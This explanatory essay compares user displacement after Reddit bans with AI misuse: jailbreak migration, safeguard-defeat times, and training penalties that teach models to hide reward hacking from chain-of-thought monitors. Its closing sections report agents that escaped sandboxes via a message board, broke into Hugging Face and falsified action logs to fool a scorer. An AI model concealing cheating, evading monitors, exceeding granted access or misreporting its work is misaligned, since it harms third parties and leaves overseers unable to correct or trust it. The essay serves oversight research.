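The word lists came from posts made before the bans, so a user who switched to new insults would look reformed when they had only concealed their hate speech. The study also measured hate speech only on Reddit. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 of the fat-shaming forum's usernames on Voat, a rival site, and concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem".

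Three years later, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two other communities to their new sites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, from posting. Leaders of each community set up a website and encouraged members to move there.

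Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one straight line to the daily figures before the move and another to the figures after it, leaving out the 15 days on either side, when activity was erratic. They used the gap between the lines to estimate the effect of the move. Daily posts fell by 55 percent of their earlier average for The_Donald and by 73 percent for Incels, and both communities attracted fewer newcomers.

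The researchers also used Google software to score the toxicity of posts that mentioned the community's favorite targets, such as leftists or feminism. For The_Donald, the toxic share of these posts rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42 percent of its earlier average, which implies an increase from roughly 2 percent to 3 percent. It then gradually fell. For Incels, the share did not change significantly.

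### A smaller community can be a worse one

People who say a ban worked and those who say it made the remaining members worse may both be right, because the first group means total toxicity and the second means the average. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ask whether halving a community's activity would be desirable if each user became 10 percent more toxic. A community that had produced 100 toxic posts a day would then produce 100 × 0.5 × 1.1 = 55, which is 45 percent fewer, although the forum would be more toxic on average. The figures for The_Donald can't be multiplied this way, because the toxic share covers only some of its posts.

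The share of toxic posts can also rise without anyone behaving differently. Imagine a forum with 90 casual members, whose posts are toxic 1 percent of the time, and 10 dedicated members, whose posts are toxic 10 percent of the time. If everyone posts equally often, 1.9 percent of all posts are toxic. If only the dedicated members move to the new site, 10 percent of posts there are toxic.

To see whether people had changed, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites. They found 8,651 for The_Donald and 286 for Incels. These members had been unusually active on Reddit, and they posted less after moving, by a geometric average of about 43 percent for The_Donald and 31 percent for Incels. The new sites had more posts per member because the heaviest posters were the ones who moved, not because moving made them post more.

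The same explanation doesn't fully account for the rise in toxicity. Among the matched members of The_Donald, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32 percent, though this figure leaves out anyone who posted nothing toxic in one of the two periods, including people who had stopped. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that members became more toxic because Reddit no longer moderated them.

The declines in posting probably overstate how much the bans deterred people, because the study followed each community to only one site. Some Incels members reportedly went to another Reddit forum, which Reddit later banned too. A small, angry group might also organize more harassment than a large one. Even so, a community that moves takes only its existing members, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues advise platforms that intend to ban a community to do so before it grows.

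### Three meanings of "jailbreak migration"

A forum member who leaves alone loses an audience. Someone who wants an AI model's help with a cyberattack doesn't need an audience, only a model that will comply, so moving may cost less. The phrase "jailbreak migration" can refer to any of three responses when a developer blocks such a request:

- **Another input.** The person stays with the same model and looks for a different kind of jailbreak. If it works and the developer's monitor misses it, this is concealment.
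- **Another model.** The person takes the request to a model with weaker safeguards, which is migration in the sense defined above.
- **Another way of getting access.** The person buys access from an unauthorized reseller. The request may still reach the original developer, but through somebody else's account, so the developer can't easily tell who sent it or enforce a ban.

A person starts the misuse in all three cases, unlike when a model misbehaves on its own. Safety testers can measure how hard it is to find another input, but researchers can learn whether people have changed models or bought resold access only by observing attackers.

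### The rising cost of a jailbreak

If attackers could replace each blocked jailbreak with another that was just as easy to find, expert testers would get past each new model as quickly as the last. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested this by trying to defeat developers' safeguards with the developers' cooperation. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of forbidden requests.

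AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. On requests related to biological weapons and similar misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The second model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Still, AISI has eventually defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested.

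Two models are too few to establish a trend, and biology is one of the areas that developers defend best. In a talk summarized in Davies (2025), *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of testers, said that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. By May 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, which come from other models and requests, but it suggests that strong safeguards are no longer limited to biology.

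Expert time may become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, and the method could reduce the human work involved.

The time needed to find a universal jailbreak is a fixed cost, like those in Yang's model, but attackers who share jailbreaks don't each have to spend that time. If a developer quickly detects and fixes the weakness, attackers have to spend time finding another jailbreak, unless they have an easier alternative.

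### Other models and resold access

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organization FAR.AI in July 2026, compares how much it would cost to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. An attacker who had spent hours on one of the two better-protected models could therefore have saved effort by switching providers.

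The differences persist among newer models. In the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons is 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. An attacker looking for weaker safeguards may not have to accept a less capable model. In data from a public competition, AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. The developer's effort on safeguards seems to matter much more.

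Open-weight models are even harder to protect. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Users can remove the refusals the model was trained to give and run it without the separate monitoring a company would add. The developer can't fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded. Davies estimated that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer or another authorized service.

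In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. The agency said attackers were combining automated hacking software, originally designed for security testing, with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that the firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. He said some used older open models whose safeguards were easy to overcome.

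This is good evidence about the tools attackers use now but much weaker evidence of migration, because neither the NCSC nor Loui said how many of these attackers had previously used a closed model or been refused by one. Some may have started with an open model, and others may have made their earlier attacks without AI.

Resold access looks more like a response to enforcement, since a person who can open an ordinary account has less reason to buy from an illegal seller. But the seller may just charge less. The customer may also live in a country the developer doesn't serve, and in that case the developer's choice of markets is the barrier, rather than its misuse safeguards. Resold access does suggest that some attackers still find closed models worth paying for, even though they could run an open one.

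### Better open models or stricter safeguards?

Open models have improved so much that attackers might have adopted them even if no other developer had tightened its safeguards. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap near the upper end of AISI's newer range. Johnson (2026) reported in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper models in general have also become much better at hacking.

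Open models can become good enough for the attacks a group has in mind even if closed models stay ahead. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held since July while open models have become more capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. A group that had always used the latest open model would have become more dangerous over those months, even though it had never moved from a closed one.

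The timing doesn't clearly favor either explanation. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches that summer. The NCSC later said the increase it reported began in September, two months before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. If many attackers were using older open models, as Loui described, better hacking software may have mattered more than either a new model or a new safeguard. That software can guide a model through a long attack, which makes an older model more useful without changing it.

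Researchers could isolate the effect of safeguards by comparing two kinds of misuse when a developer tightens its safeguards against only one. Suppose a developer strengthens its safeguards against hacking but not against fraud. Over the next few months, incidents involving open models rise from 40 to 100 for hacking and from 40 to 70 for fraud. If open models improved equally for both purposes, improvement would account for 30 of the 60 additional hacking incidents, and the stricter safeguards would account for the other 30.

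The developer would also need to know how much hacking misuse had fallen on its own model. If it fell by 80 incidents there and rose by 30 on open models, that would suggest that most of the 80 had stopped or moved somewhere the researchers did not count. Since a new open model may improve more at hacking than at fraud, researchers would need to repeat the comparison across several safeguard changes and model releases.

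Tracing individual attackers would give more direct evidence. A closed-model developer knows which accounts it banned and when, but not what their owners did next. Investigators who respond to a break-in may be able to identify the group and the model it used, but they rarely know whether an AI company had banned that group. Combining the two records would show how many banned users reappeared with an open model, and how many groups changed models without being banned, which would mean they moved for some other reason, such as price.

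Companies would also have to count misuse in comparable ways. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a shared rating scale proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The scale would grade a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It could help developers tell whether serious jailbreaks were becoming less common across the industry or only on one company's models, but it would not show where a particular attacker had gone.

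### What attackers lose with a weaker model

Moving misuse to a less capable model can reduce harm, even if none of the misuse stops. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), testers switched off both models' cyber safeguards and set them to break into a simulated network with strong security. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Kimi K3.1 Pro also failed to complete AISI's hardest simulation. Safeguards that keep attackers away from the best closed models may therefore protect some well-defended networks for now, even if those attackers all switch to open models.

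Denying attackers better models does much less to protect poorly defended networks, because an old open model may be able to exploit flaws that organizations should have fixed years ago. According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses behind the recent attacks were new, and the tools gave attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Loui described a case in which an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw at an Argentine healthcare organization in 90 minutes.

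Where the stronger model does matter, its safeguards mainly give defenders time. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period before attackers can cheaply get the same capability elsewhere. If open models stay four to seven months behind the newest closed models, defenders have roughly that long to find and fix the weaknesses those closed models can exploit, though this helps little if organizations don't install the fixes.

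But once an attacker switches to an open model, the closed model's developer can no longer read their requests, close their account or warn a likely victim, and nobody else may be monitoring an open model on a private computer. The attack still leaves traces on the victim's network. According to Johnson, the NCSC officials noted that fast, large-scale attacks are noisy, which gives defenders a chance to detect them whichever model the attacker used.

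## Why penalizing detected misbehavior in training can hide it

A penalty in training changes the AI model itself, so the model can become harder to catch without deciding anything, unlike a banned user who decides to look for another AI model and moves to it.

Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning and gives no reward to any attempt in which a monitor catches it cheating. In 1,000 attempts, the model cheats 100 times and the monitor catches 90. The other ten keep their reward. The monitor may have missed them for trivial reasons, for example because the model's written reasoning was brief and happened not to mention the cheating. Training still makes the model more likely to behave as it did in those ten attempts and less likely to behave as it did in the 90.

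A patrol displaces a burglar only if he notices it, thinks of an alternative and decides the alternative is worth the trouble, and many street offenders seem never to get that far. A model in training can shift to undetected misbehavior without a plan or any knowledge of the monitor, because the developer's training procedure tries out alternatives and reinforces those that get more reward.

In *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg compares this process to natural selection. The immune system destroys tumor cells that it recognizes, which can leave a tumor made up of cells it doesn't recognize. Hochberg also cites an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. The researcher Ofria tested the organisms in a separate environment and eliminated any that copied themselves faster there than their parents did. The organisms evolved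 to recognize the test and stop copying themselves during it, although they were too simple to intend to deceive anyone.

The comparison understates the problem because mutations occur whether or not they help an organism, whereas training usually adjusts a model to increase its expected reward. A penalty can therefore produce new forms of undetected cheating as well as favor existing ones.

Controls outside training don't have this effect by themselves, because an output filter or a stricter sandbox doesn't change the model's weights. But if the developer rewards the model for not triggering the filter, or releases whichever version triggers it least, the filter starts to select for behavior it misses.

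### Four possible actions

Hochberg turns this argument into a simple mathematical model. An agent receives a series of tasks, such as programming problems that automated tests will score. Some tasks have no honest solution, perhaps because a test contains a mistake. The agent can do one of four things:

- It can work honestly. This earns a reward of 1 on a solvable task, at a cost of e. On an unsolvable task the agent gives up, which earns and costs nothing.
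- It can cheat overtly, at a cost of k.
- It can cheat in a concealed way, which costs k plus a further c.
- It can report that the task can't be solved. This earns nothing unless the developer decides to pay for such reports.

A cost here is anything that lowers the agent's score in training, such as a greater risk of failing. The monitor detects overt cheating with probability d₁ and concealed cheating with a lower probability, d₂. Cheating that is merely subtle counts as concealed.

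Before there is a penalty, overt cheating pays 1 − k and concealed cheating pays 1 − k − c. The agent has no reason to conceal anything, and it cheats on every task if cheating costs less than honest work. The developer then withholds the reward whenever the monitor detects cheating. The expected payoffs become

overt cheating: 1 − d₁ − k

concealed cheating: 1 − d₂ − k − c.

If the agent assigns probability w to the task being unsolvable, its expected payoff from honest work is (1 − w)(1 − e).

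Concealed cheating now pays more than overt cheating if

d₁ − d₂ > c,

which means that the agent saves more reward by avoiding detection than it spends on concealment. Concealed cheating pays more than giving up if

d₂ < 1 − k − c.

When both conditions hold, the agent still prefers honest work on tasks that it expects to solve. It conceals its cheating only where

w > 1 − (1 − d₂ − k − c)/(1 − e).

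The agent's confidence that it can complete a task determines whether it switches to another method, as the duty at stake did for importers in Yang's model of customs evasion. If the agent expects to fail, it has little to lose by giving up honest work.

### A penalty with numbers

Suppose cheating takes 0.05 units of effort, concealing it takes another 0.05, and honest work takes 0.20. The monitor detects 90 percent of overt cheating and 20 percent of concealed cheating.

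| Action | Payoff before the penalty | Payoff after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work on a solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honest work on an unsolvable task | 0 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Reporting that a task can't be solved | 0 | 0 |

The penalty takes away almost all of the payoff from overt cheating but less than a quarter of the payoff from concealed cheating. Honest work now has the highest payoff on a task the agent is sure it can solve. The agent conceals its cheating on any task it thinks is more than 12.5 percent likely to be unsolvable, since 1 − 0.70/0.80 = 0.125.

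Now suppose the agent gets 1,000 tasks, 300 of them unsolvable. The number the monitor flags depends on how well the agent can tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

| | Tasks with cheating | Tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 1,000 | 900 |
| After the penalty, if the agent knows which tasks are unsolvable | 300 | 60 |
| After the penalty, if the agent can't tell them apart | 1,000 | 200 |

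If the agent knows which tasks are unsolvable, the penalty deters it from cheating on 700 tasks, and it conceals its cheating on the other 300. Flags fall by 93 percent and cheating by 70 percent. If the agent can't tell, it treats every task as 30 percent likely to be unsolvable, which is above its threshold, and conceals its cheating on all of them. Flags still fall by 78 percent, but cheating doesn't fall at all.

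The same penalty would lead the agent to work honestly on every task if only 100 of the tasks were unsolvable and the agent couldn't tell which. Honest work would then yield an average reward of 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72 per task, slightly more than the 0.70 from concealed cheating.

A developer might respond by improving the monitor. Detecting more overt cheating would make no difference, because the agent has already abandoned it. Detecting half of the concealed cheating would lower its payoff to 0.40, and the agent would then use it only on tasks it thought were more likely than not to be unsolvable. The monitor would have to detect more than 90 percent of concealed cheating to make its payoff lower than that of giving up. Even then, overt cheating would have a payoff of 0.05, so ending all cheating on unsolvable tasks would also require detecting more than 95 percent of overt cheating.

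Besides withholding the reward, the developer could also subtract a penalty each time the monitor flags an attempt. If the monitor never flags honest work, a penalty of more than 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 times the reward would make concealed cheating earn less than giving up. If the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts, the penalty must exceed 0.70/(0.20 − 0.05), or about 4.7 times the reward. If it flags honest work as often as concealed cheating, no penalty is large enough. The developer also can't calculate the right penalty from the monitor's flags alone, because they don't show how much concealed cheating the monitor misses.

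Hochberg keeps the detection rates fixed, which may be optimistic. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor. In the example, if the detection rate for concealed cheating fell from 20 to 10 percent, the reward for concealment would be 0.80, the same as for honest work on a task the agent was certain it could solve. Baum also argues that such an agent may come to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what its developers want. These conclusions come from an analysis of incentives, which shows what training rewards but not how often real models learn it.

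### How long a penalty can seem to work

Concealed cheating is usually rare when the penalty begins, because overt cheating earned more reward until then. It can take a long time to spread. In one set of Hochberg's simulations, a small neural network couldn't distinguish solvable tasks from the 30 percent that were unsolvable. After the penalty began, the network first became honest on almost every task. Concealed cheating then spread from a very low level until the network did it on every task. A developer who checked during the first phase would have correctly concluded that the cheating had stopped.

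The delay is much longer when concealment is rare at the start. Hochberg ran further simulations in which the network could recognize unsolvable tasks, and measured how many training updates passed before concealment became the most likely response to those tasks. The median was 250 updates when the network initially concealed its cheating in about 1 percent of attempts, 1,950 at 0.3 percent and 18,450 at 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, seven of the 20 runs had not reached that point after 20,000 updates. With Adam, a different and widely used training algorithm, the delay grew much more slowly as concealment became rarer.

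A training run might therefore end before concealment spreads, but a developer can't count on that without knowing how often the model already conceals misbehavior. Hochberg's conditions follow from the assumptions of the mathematical model, and it is still unclear whether they describe the training of large language models. Experiments with real models have produced evidence both for and against this.

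### Penalties on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. Developers may also be tempted to penalize a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning.

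In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues trained a reasoning model on coding tasks and penalized it whenever a second language model, which read its reasoning, flagged cheating. According to Hochberg's summary, the model was more capable and better aligned after limited training. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intention to do so. The researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning and accept some loss of performance, which they called a "monitorability tax".

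Google ran into a similar problem by accident, in a small training run that it did not use for any product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty meant for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

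| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the second row reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone relying on a monitor that counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by a quarter.

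Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less, though it rests on a single pair of runs. It isn't evidence that the penalty caused the 26 percent rise in hacking, which can also spread during training simply because it earns reward.

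The unmentioned hacks were hidden only from a monitor that read the reasoning. They were still visible in the solutions, which is how Google could count them. Other models might also respond differently. Cheng points out that Gemini models tend to have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models. Leaving something out may be easy for such a model, which corresponds to a low c in Hochberg's model.

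Google has cited the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. According to Hochberg, when OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag an attempt, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the attempt in the training data. This protects the monitor's reliability but doesn't discourage the misbehavior. In the worked example, an agent that faced no penalty would cheat openly on all 1,000 tasks. The developer could count the cheating accurately but would need another way to reduce it, such as removing the reward for cheating.

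### Penalties that removed the misbehavior

Penalties have also worked. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a test of one at Anthropic. Researchers told models how to cheat, then trained them in coding environments the company had used for its Claude models. The models learned to cheat and went on to misbehave in other ways. When asked to write a program for detecting reward hacking, the model in the main experiment tried to sabotage the program in 12 percent of trials.

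In another version of the experiment, a classifier penalized reward hacks during training. Hochberg reports that this prevented both the hacking and its spread to other misbehavior. The hacks were easy to detect, however. According to Hochberg, a penalty can work in these conditions if the model has no concealed form of cheating that the classifier would miss, or tries one too rarely for it to spread. The result supports early penalties against obvious cheating, but doesn't show that they would work against subtler kinds.

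MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried to correct the models that had learned to cheat, using standard safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. The models then behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned when they worked as agents. This falls short of displacement, since the safety training would have had to increase their misbehavior as agents. It fits Baum's argument that models can learn to follow safety rules only in settings that resemble their training.

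Cundy and Gleave varied the monitor itself in *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion* (2025). They trained language models to produce preferred responses and penalized those that a lie detector flagged. When the detector was less accurate, the models learned to evade it and deceived in more than 85 percent of their responses. They responded honestly when the detector was more accurate or when training used stronger regularization, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behavior.

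This experiment is most relevant to Hochberg's model, in which whether a penalty works depends largely on detecting concealed cheating. That model doesn't treat regularization separately, but regularization could further discourage concealment if evading the detector required a large change in the trained model's behavior.

Hochberg also lists four studies mainly about evasion. In each, misbehavior persisted under some training conditions but became harder to detect.

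These studies can't establish how often penalties backfire. Hochberg chose them to illustrate a theory, and researchers who expect to find evasion tend to create conditions in which it can occur. None of the studies measured all the costs and detection rates in Hochberg's conditions. Without those figures, almost any result can be made to fit the theory, because one could infer good or poor detection from whether the penalty worked. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common, which could make such theories easier to test.

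### Fewer failures under stronger penalties

Taufeeque and colleagues reported a larger set of results in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), after training coding models under many combinations of settings. They rewarded a model for passing one visible test, withheld further tests, and penalized the model according to the score of a deception probe, a small classifier that scores a model's internal activity for signs of deception.

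Hochberg reanalyzed 266 of these training runs, along with some that had no probe penalty. One measure was the gap between the share of solutions that passed the visible test and the share that passed all the tests. The original study's threshold for calling a model deceptive was a gap above 30 percentage points, although ordinary programming errors can also widen the gap.

| Strength of the probe penalty | Training runs | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
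|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| 1 | 86 | 46 (53%) |
| 3 | 90 | 31 (34%) |
| 10 | 90 | 13 (14%) |

Failures became much less common as the penalty grew stronger. If penalties had mainly taught models to hide the same behavior, failures should have stayed about as common, because they are identified from test results and not from the probe. Hochberg therefore says the reanalysis doesn't show that penalties increased concealment. The pattern would also fit the theory if the strongest penalties exceeded the fine needed to make concealed cheating unprofitable, but the data don't include the payoffs needed to check this.

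A low probe score was still a poor guide to how a model behaved. Hochberg selected the 119 runs that ended with a score of 0.1 or less, which a developer might have taken as a sign of honesty. The gap was above 10 percentage points in 75 of them (63 percent), compared with 56 percent of all 266 runs, so choosing models with low scores would have been no better than choosing at random.

One reason is that training can change a model's internal activity until the probe no longer reads it correctly. To check for this, Hochberg used the same probe's scores on the original model as it processed the trained model's answers. This second check flagged 52 of the 119 runs, including 42 with gaps above 10 points. But 33 of the 67 runs that passed both checks also had gaps that large, all with weak regularization.

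The screening did so badly partly because its cutoff was 0.1. For four of the six combinations of model and probe, even the most strongly regularized runs scored above 0.1, and all of those runs had small gaps. The screening therefore rejected many of the best-behaved models. Internal activity also drifted in runs without any probe penalty, so a penalty isn't necessarily the cause of a misleadingly low score.

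In the table, stronger penalties went with better behavior across the runs, but a developer screening one model with only the probe's score could not have known whether that model was among the better ones. The penalties also applied throughout training, so the results don't show what happens when a developer introduces one after discovering a failure, as the developer does in Hochberg's model.

### When graders read the reasoning by accident

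In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders, the AI models that score attempts during training, had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models. The company found the problem after building a system to search for it. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training was unlikely to have made that reasoning much less useful to monitors. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. OpenAI's measure of how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning also stayed fairly steady during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for one model,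 GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

OpenAI's case probably differed from Google's accident in how much the reward depended on the reasoning. In Google's run, a model could lose reward for mentioning a shortcut. OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning but seem to have made little use of it, and the affected grader scored only 1.5 percent of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If mentioning something hardly changes the reward, training puts little pressure on the model to stop mentioning it.

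Redwood Research estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern that the mistake would otherwise have caused. Part of the remaining concern is about rare statements. If GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader had marked it down each time, this would have happened in only 15 of every million total attempts. The model could have learned to stop mentioning such goals without any change in OpenAI's overall measure. Redwood put the chance that the mistake suppressed evidence of this kind at roughly 3 percent.

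Even if it did, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But researchers might no longer learn that a model had troubling goals before it acted on them.

The size of commercial training runs makes it hard to rule this out. A tiny fraction of a very large run can be more training than most published experiments use, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how large its runs are. OpenAI did report several experiments in which grading the reasoning didn't change the properties it tested, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Those results are reassuring about the properties OpenAI measured, but a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might disappear faster than those properties.

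Keeping graders away from the reasoning may not be enough to protect it. Redwood Research notes that rewarding or penalizing a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, even if no grader sees the reasoning. Developers also train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, so if an older model learned to leave things out of its reasoning because a grader read it, a new model could inherit the habit.

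## AI agents that find routes their developers did not watch

A penalty or a block can only cover routes that the developer has thought of, and the computer environments where AI agents work usually offer others. An unintended affordance is something an environment lets an agent do that the environment's designers neither planned nor watched. For example, if an office printer displays the title of every document in its queue, two employees whose manager has forbidden them to email each other could exchange messages in the titles. The printer is working properly, and the manager wouldn't think to check it because they don't know it can carry messages.

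### A software store becomes a message board

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents in sandboxes, many of which had no internet access and no approved way for agents to contact one another. The agents still needed ordinary software, so the company let them use a shared login to download it from a store on its internal network. OpenAI's technical report, published that August, describes what the agents did with the store.

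On May 12 an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this the next day and began writing their own, which they could do with the login OpenAI had given them. By May 26, agents had also exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

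An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know how significant it was. On June 26 agents gained administrator access to the store. A security alert the next day led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' traffic overwhelmed the store and took it down. Investigators found only after the outage that agents had taken over the store.

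On July 5 and 6, OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared login, blocked the flaws it had found and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. The rebuild also erased the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 6, 01:16 | The rebuilt store comes online. |
| July 6, 12:56 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it fail. |
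| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet again. |
| July 8, 16:01 | An agent writes the first message on a new board. |
| July 8, about 23:00 | Another agent starts the board that becomes the main one. |

The new boards used features of the store that the repair had not covered. They were the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the closest substitute for the old board that the new restrictions allowed.

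### From the message board to Hugging Face

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by July 13. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 95 percent were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards.

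Most of the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must use a given weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of secret text as proof of success. Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to generate the text without doing the task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained it. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check this, so they spent days trying to fool it.

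Some of them thought they might find clues on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 10 an agent found valid Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next day it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, with about 700 involved in total. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data before the company locked them out on July 13.

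Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found out on July 20, while investigating an alert about its own network.

In Yang's model of customs evasion, a fixed cost keeps small importers from switching to another method. The message board largely removed the equivalent barrier for the agents, because once one agent had found a way in, hundreds could use it. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances on the test.

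Agents also developed ways to mislead the scorer by falsifying the record of their actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, and all of these entries were small tests. The agents discussed these plans openly in their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer would not read it.

Not all of the agents joined in. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't."

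METR's numbers are approximate. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions. The data cover most but not all of the communication, because the agents under investigation also exchanged some files through outside services. The data also leave out agents that never used the board, so they can't show how many could have used it but didn't.

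### Which agents went looking

An agent's task was a strong predictor of whether it would end up on the board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

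Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the weakness the task names. OpenAI's models had failed to solve only 22 percent, perhaps because models had solved some of these tasks in unintended ways that the scorer didn't detect. The concentration of unsolved tasks on the board fits Hochberg's model, in which agents cheat when they doubt they can finish a task honestly.

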